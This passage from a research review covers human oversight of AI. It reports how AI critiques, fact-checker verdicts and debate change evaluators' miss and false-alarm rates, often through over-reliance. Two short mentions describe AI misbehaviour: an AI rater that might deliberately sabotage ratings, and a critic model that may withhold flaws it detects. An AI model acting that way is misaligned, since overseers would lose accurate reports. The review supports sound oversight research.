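In chain A from the first section, a model calculates a 25% discount on 24 euros as 8 euros. Suppose three evaluators read in a critique that step 2 is wrong because a quarter of 24 is 6. The critique leads one to recheck step 2 and see the mistake. Another had forgotten how to calculate a percentage and learns it from the critique. The third rejects the chain without checking because the critique sounds authoritative.

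All three evaluators catch the error, so an experiment with only flawed reasoning chains and correct critiques can't distinguish them. Researchers also need to include sound chains and incorrect critiques.

| What the evaluator sees | If critiques direct attention | If critiques supply knowledge | If evaluators simply believe critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain, true critique | Fewer misses | Fewer misses | Fewer misses |
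| Flawed chain, step named without a reason | Most of the benefit remains | Most of the benefit disappears | Most of the benefit remains |
| Sound chain, false critique | Few extra false alarms | Depends on whether the evaluator can check the claim | Many extra false alarms |
| Flawed chain, "no problems found" | Little change, or some extra misses if they stop looking | Little change | Many extra misses |

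An evaluator who accepts an AI critic's verdicts without checking them has the critic's miss rate and false-alarm rate, which may be better than their own. But the developer then pays for a human judgement that adds no information to the critic's.

If an AI critic reports no flaws, that is also weak evidence that an output is sound. Saunders and colleagues compared their model's yes-or-no judgement of whether a summary had a flaw with its ability to describe one. The yes-or-no judgement was the better guide to quality, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. The model may therefore have had information about flaws that it didn't include in its critiques.

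### What happens when the AI is wrong

Few studies have run these tests in full. In the AAAI 2026 conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues observe that oversight experiments have mostly measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they find the real error. Their dataset could be used to test error-finding, but they used it to compare AI models rather than people with and without help.

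*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared people's accuracy when an AI fact-checker was right and when it was wrong. Raters recruited online checked whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. One group worked unaided, and nine others each saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output. The groups averaged about 72 people. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of them, so raters saw plenty of wrong advice without the researchers planting any.

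| What raters saw | Rater accuracy when the AI was right | Rater accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Reliably worse than with no help |
| The same, with the AI's confidence | 84% | Reliably worse than with no help |
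| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Seeing the AI's verdict with its explanation made raters do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as we would expect if they believed the AI. Adding a confidence score didn't prevent this. A verdict with a confidence score but no explanation also made raters do worse when the AI was wrong, while the drop for a verdict alone was not statistically significant.

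Showing raters only search results and quotations avoided over-reliance. The raters had to draw their own conclusions, and the quotations may have been useful even when the AI's conclusion was wrong. Jain and colleagues note that *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, an earlier fact-checking study, also found that retrieved material avoided over-reliance.

The evidence that explained verdicts lowered accuracy is stronger than the evidence that quotations raised it. Quotations raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023), but the study compared nine formats against one baseline, so one p-value that low could easily arise by chance. The drop in accuracy from explained verdicts had a p-value below 0.001.

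The benefit also disappeared in a later round, by which time the same pool of raters had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped reliably on the 280 difficult sentences, and showing raters the full output, with verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy overall.

Jain and colleagues report whether verdicts matched the gold label, but they don't give separate rates for false and true sentences. When the AI was wrong, it might have approved a false sentence or rejected a true one, so the drop in accuracy could come from misses, false alarms or both.

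### Fewer corrections with AI help

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report a miss rate for one kind of material in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on eight sets of questions and combined three people's answers into each verdict. The help raters received was closer to a proposed answer than to a critique. It came in two formats, both taken from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, the AI split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

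Raters judging detailed plans for actions by AI agents missed 10.3% of the unsafe plans when unaided, 18.8% with candidate answers and 15.1% with subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with this help, so they had apparently become more willing to approve plans, as the students in *HoT* did when they saw highlighted text.

Across all the material, unaided groups gave the right answer on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. Groups that saw Sonnet's candidate answers did so only 20.6% of the time. With subtasks from Google's Gemini, the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% unaided, 61.7% with candidates and 64.5% with subtasks), because raters did better on questions the models got right. Overall accuracy alone would therefore have hidden most of the decline on questions the models got wrong.

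Shi and colleagues caution that the help may not have caused the change seen in these comparisons. Each format also used a different AI model, so the experiment can't show whether the format or the model mattered more.

People can apparently be misled by candidate answers even when they don't know which one the AI prefers. On a set of questions about deceptive AI behaviour, the AI sometimes ranked a wrong answer first when raters were also shown a correct one. In those cases, when raters chose a listed answer, they picked the correct one only 11% of the time, compared with 33% for choosing at random among three. Since the ranking was hidden, they presumably found the wrong answers more convincing, perhaps for the same reasons the AI ranked a wrong one first.

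In *EduPanel*, researchers showed experts AI scores for teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the scores. The experts missed 56% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They revised their own ratings only 21% of the time when the AI score was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right. The researchers classed 17% of the revisions on wrong scores as misdirected, or about 11 of 312 ratings. The experts therefore often missed the AI's errors but seldom adopted them. Having their own ratings to compare with may have protected them, but the study didn't test this separately.

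### Arguments for one answer or for both

People may also trust an AI because they know it is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 participants that a GPT-4 model was correct most of the time and let them discuss difficult two-option questions with it. The model's accuracy was 75%. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

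In a second study, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online, and one group also received research guidance from the model. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. More research therefore does not reliably help evaluators who start from the answer they are supposed to test.

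Debate experiments often include a similar one-sided condition called consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found judges less accurate with a consultant than with two opposing debaters. Human consultants caused many of their judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and so were less accurate.

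One-sided advice can also increase confidence without correcting a mistake. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19. When judges with mainstream views were wrong both before and after the discussion, their confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy (one-sided advice) and 9.9% after debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged claims about ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after a debate, so their first judgments provide an unaided baseline. Their accuracy improved after the debate, and those who began with less confidence benefited more.

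All these debate experiments measured whether judges chose the right answer, not whether they found the faulty step in the losing side's reasoning.

### Aided and unaided rates

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) measures how much critiques help evaluators who can already see AI answers. Thirty-two college graduates, most of them full-time annotators, answered 64 difficult exam questions per subject. At one stage they saw two AI solutions, and at the next they also saw two AI critiques of those solutions. With a large model's solutions to math questions, the critiques raised accuracy from 68.8% to 70.3%, or one more right answer. With a smaller model, the critiques added two right answers in math and five in English. These gains are small enough that they could be due to chance.

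The table puts these results beside the others that have a comparable unaided figure. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Task | Help | Miss rate, unaided → aided | False-alarm rate, unaided → aided | All answers wrong, unaided → aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries (Saunders and colleagues) | Up to eight AI critiques | 73% → 55% | – | – |
| Planted bugs in short programs (McAleese and colleagues) | AI critique as a draft | About 75% → – | – | – |
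| Planted issues in longer programs (Tufano and colleagues) | AI review as a draft | 50% → 50% | – | – |
| Unsafe plans (Shi and colleagues) | Up to three candidate answers | 10% → 19% | Fell | – |
| Unsafe plans (Shi and colleagues) | AI answers to parts of the task | 10% → 15% | Fell | – |
| Accuracy of difficult sentences (Jain and colleagues) | Search results and quotations | – | – | 31% → 27% |
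| Exam math with two AI solutions (Wen, Lou and colleagues) | Two AI critiques | – | – | 31% → 30% |

No row in the table reports both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so the table can't show whether help made evaluators more sensitive to flaws or only stricter or more lenient. The clearest reduction in misses comes from summaries that all contained a flaw, so there were no flawless summaries for an overly suspicious evaluator to flag by mistake.

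### Does a person add anything to a better critic?

If a critic already finds more flaws than a person does, the person can help by finding what it missed or by removing its false objections. They can also do harm by deleting true ones. If the critic catches a share c of the flaws, the person keeps a share k of its true objections and finds a share h of the flaws it missed, then together they catch

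ck + (1 − c)h

CriticGPT caught roughly 85% of bugs. If a contractor reviewing its critiques found 25% of the bugs it missed, the same rate as contractors working without AI, the catch rate would rise by nearly 4 points. Deleting just 4.4% of CriticGPT's correct objections would cancel that gain. The real gain is probably smaller, because the bugs CriticGPT misses tend to be harder to find and McAleese and colleagues' contractors seldom added much to a critique, though they did remove invented problems.

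Results from other fields also give reason to doubt that AI-written critiques help. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which *Confirmation bias* summarizes, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI and worse when the AI was more accurate. However, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

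People can still help if they judge only the cases where the AI is weak. On all 1,918 sentences in Jain and colleagues' study, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Letting people decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

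The figure reached 91.3% when raters also saw quotations from the fact-checker. Some of that extra gain may come from practice, because the researchers collected the aided votes later and some raters could have taken part before. They also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the combined results are probably slightly better than they would be on new material.

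Shi and colleagues found no such gain on average across their wider set of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and forms of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the human and AI answers was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better source. The AI models' stated confidence only moderately predicted when they were wrong.

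They nevertheless argue that people can contribute something. Unaided groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which answer to choose would score 78.0% instead of Sonnet's 65.3%. That calculation alone doesn't show that people know anything useful, because on yes-or-no questions random guesses would be right on half of the AI's errors, a larger share than the groups managed on this mixture of questions. Better evidence is that the groups were nearly as accurate as Sonnet overall, and their errors overlapped less with either model's than the two models' errors did with each other.

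The exam experiment also offers some support. People who saw the large model's math solutions and critiques scored 70.3%, compared with 43.8% for people working alone and 64.1% for the model when it judged the same kind of material. Their lead over the model is about four questions out of 64, so it could be chance.

Jain and colleagues argue for keeping people involved even if AI raters become more accurate, because people have to say what they want when values change or a situation is new, and because an AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. An independent human check would help against sabotage, but the experiments suggest that evaluators judge less independently when they see the AI's verdict and explanation first. Shi and colleagues propose asking for the human judgement first, as Tufano and colleagues did for code review. Neither group tested whether this lowers the miss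 rate.
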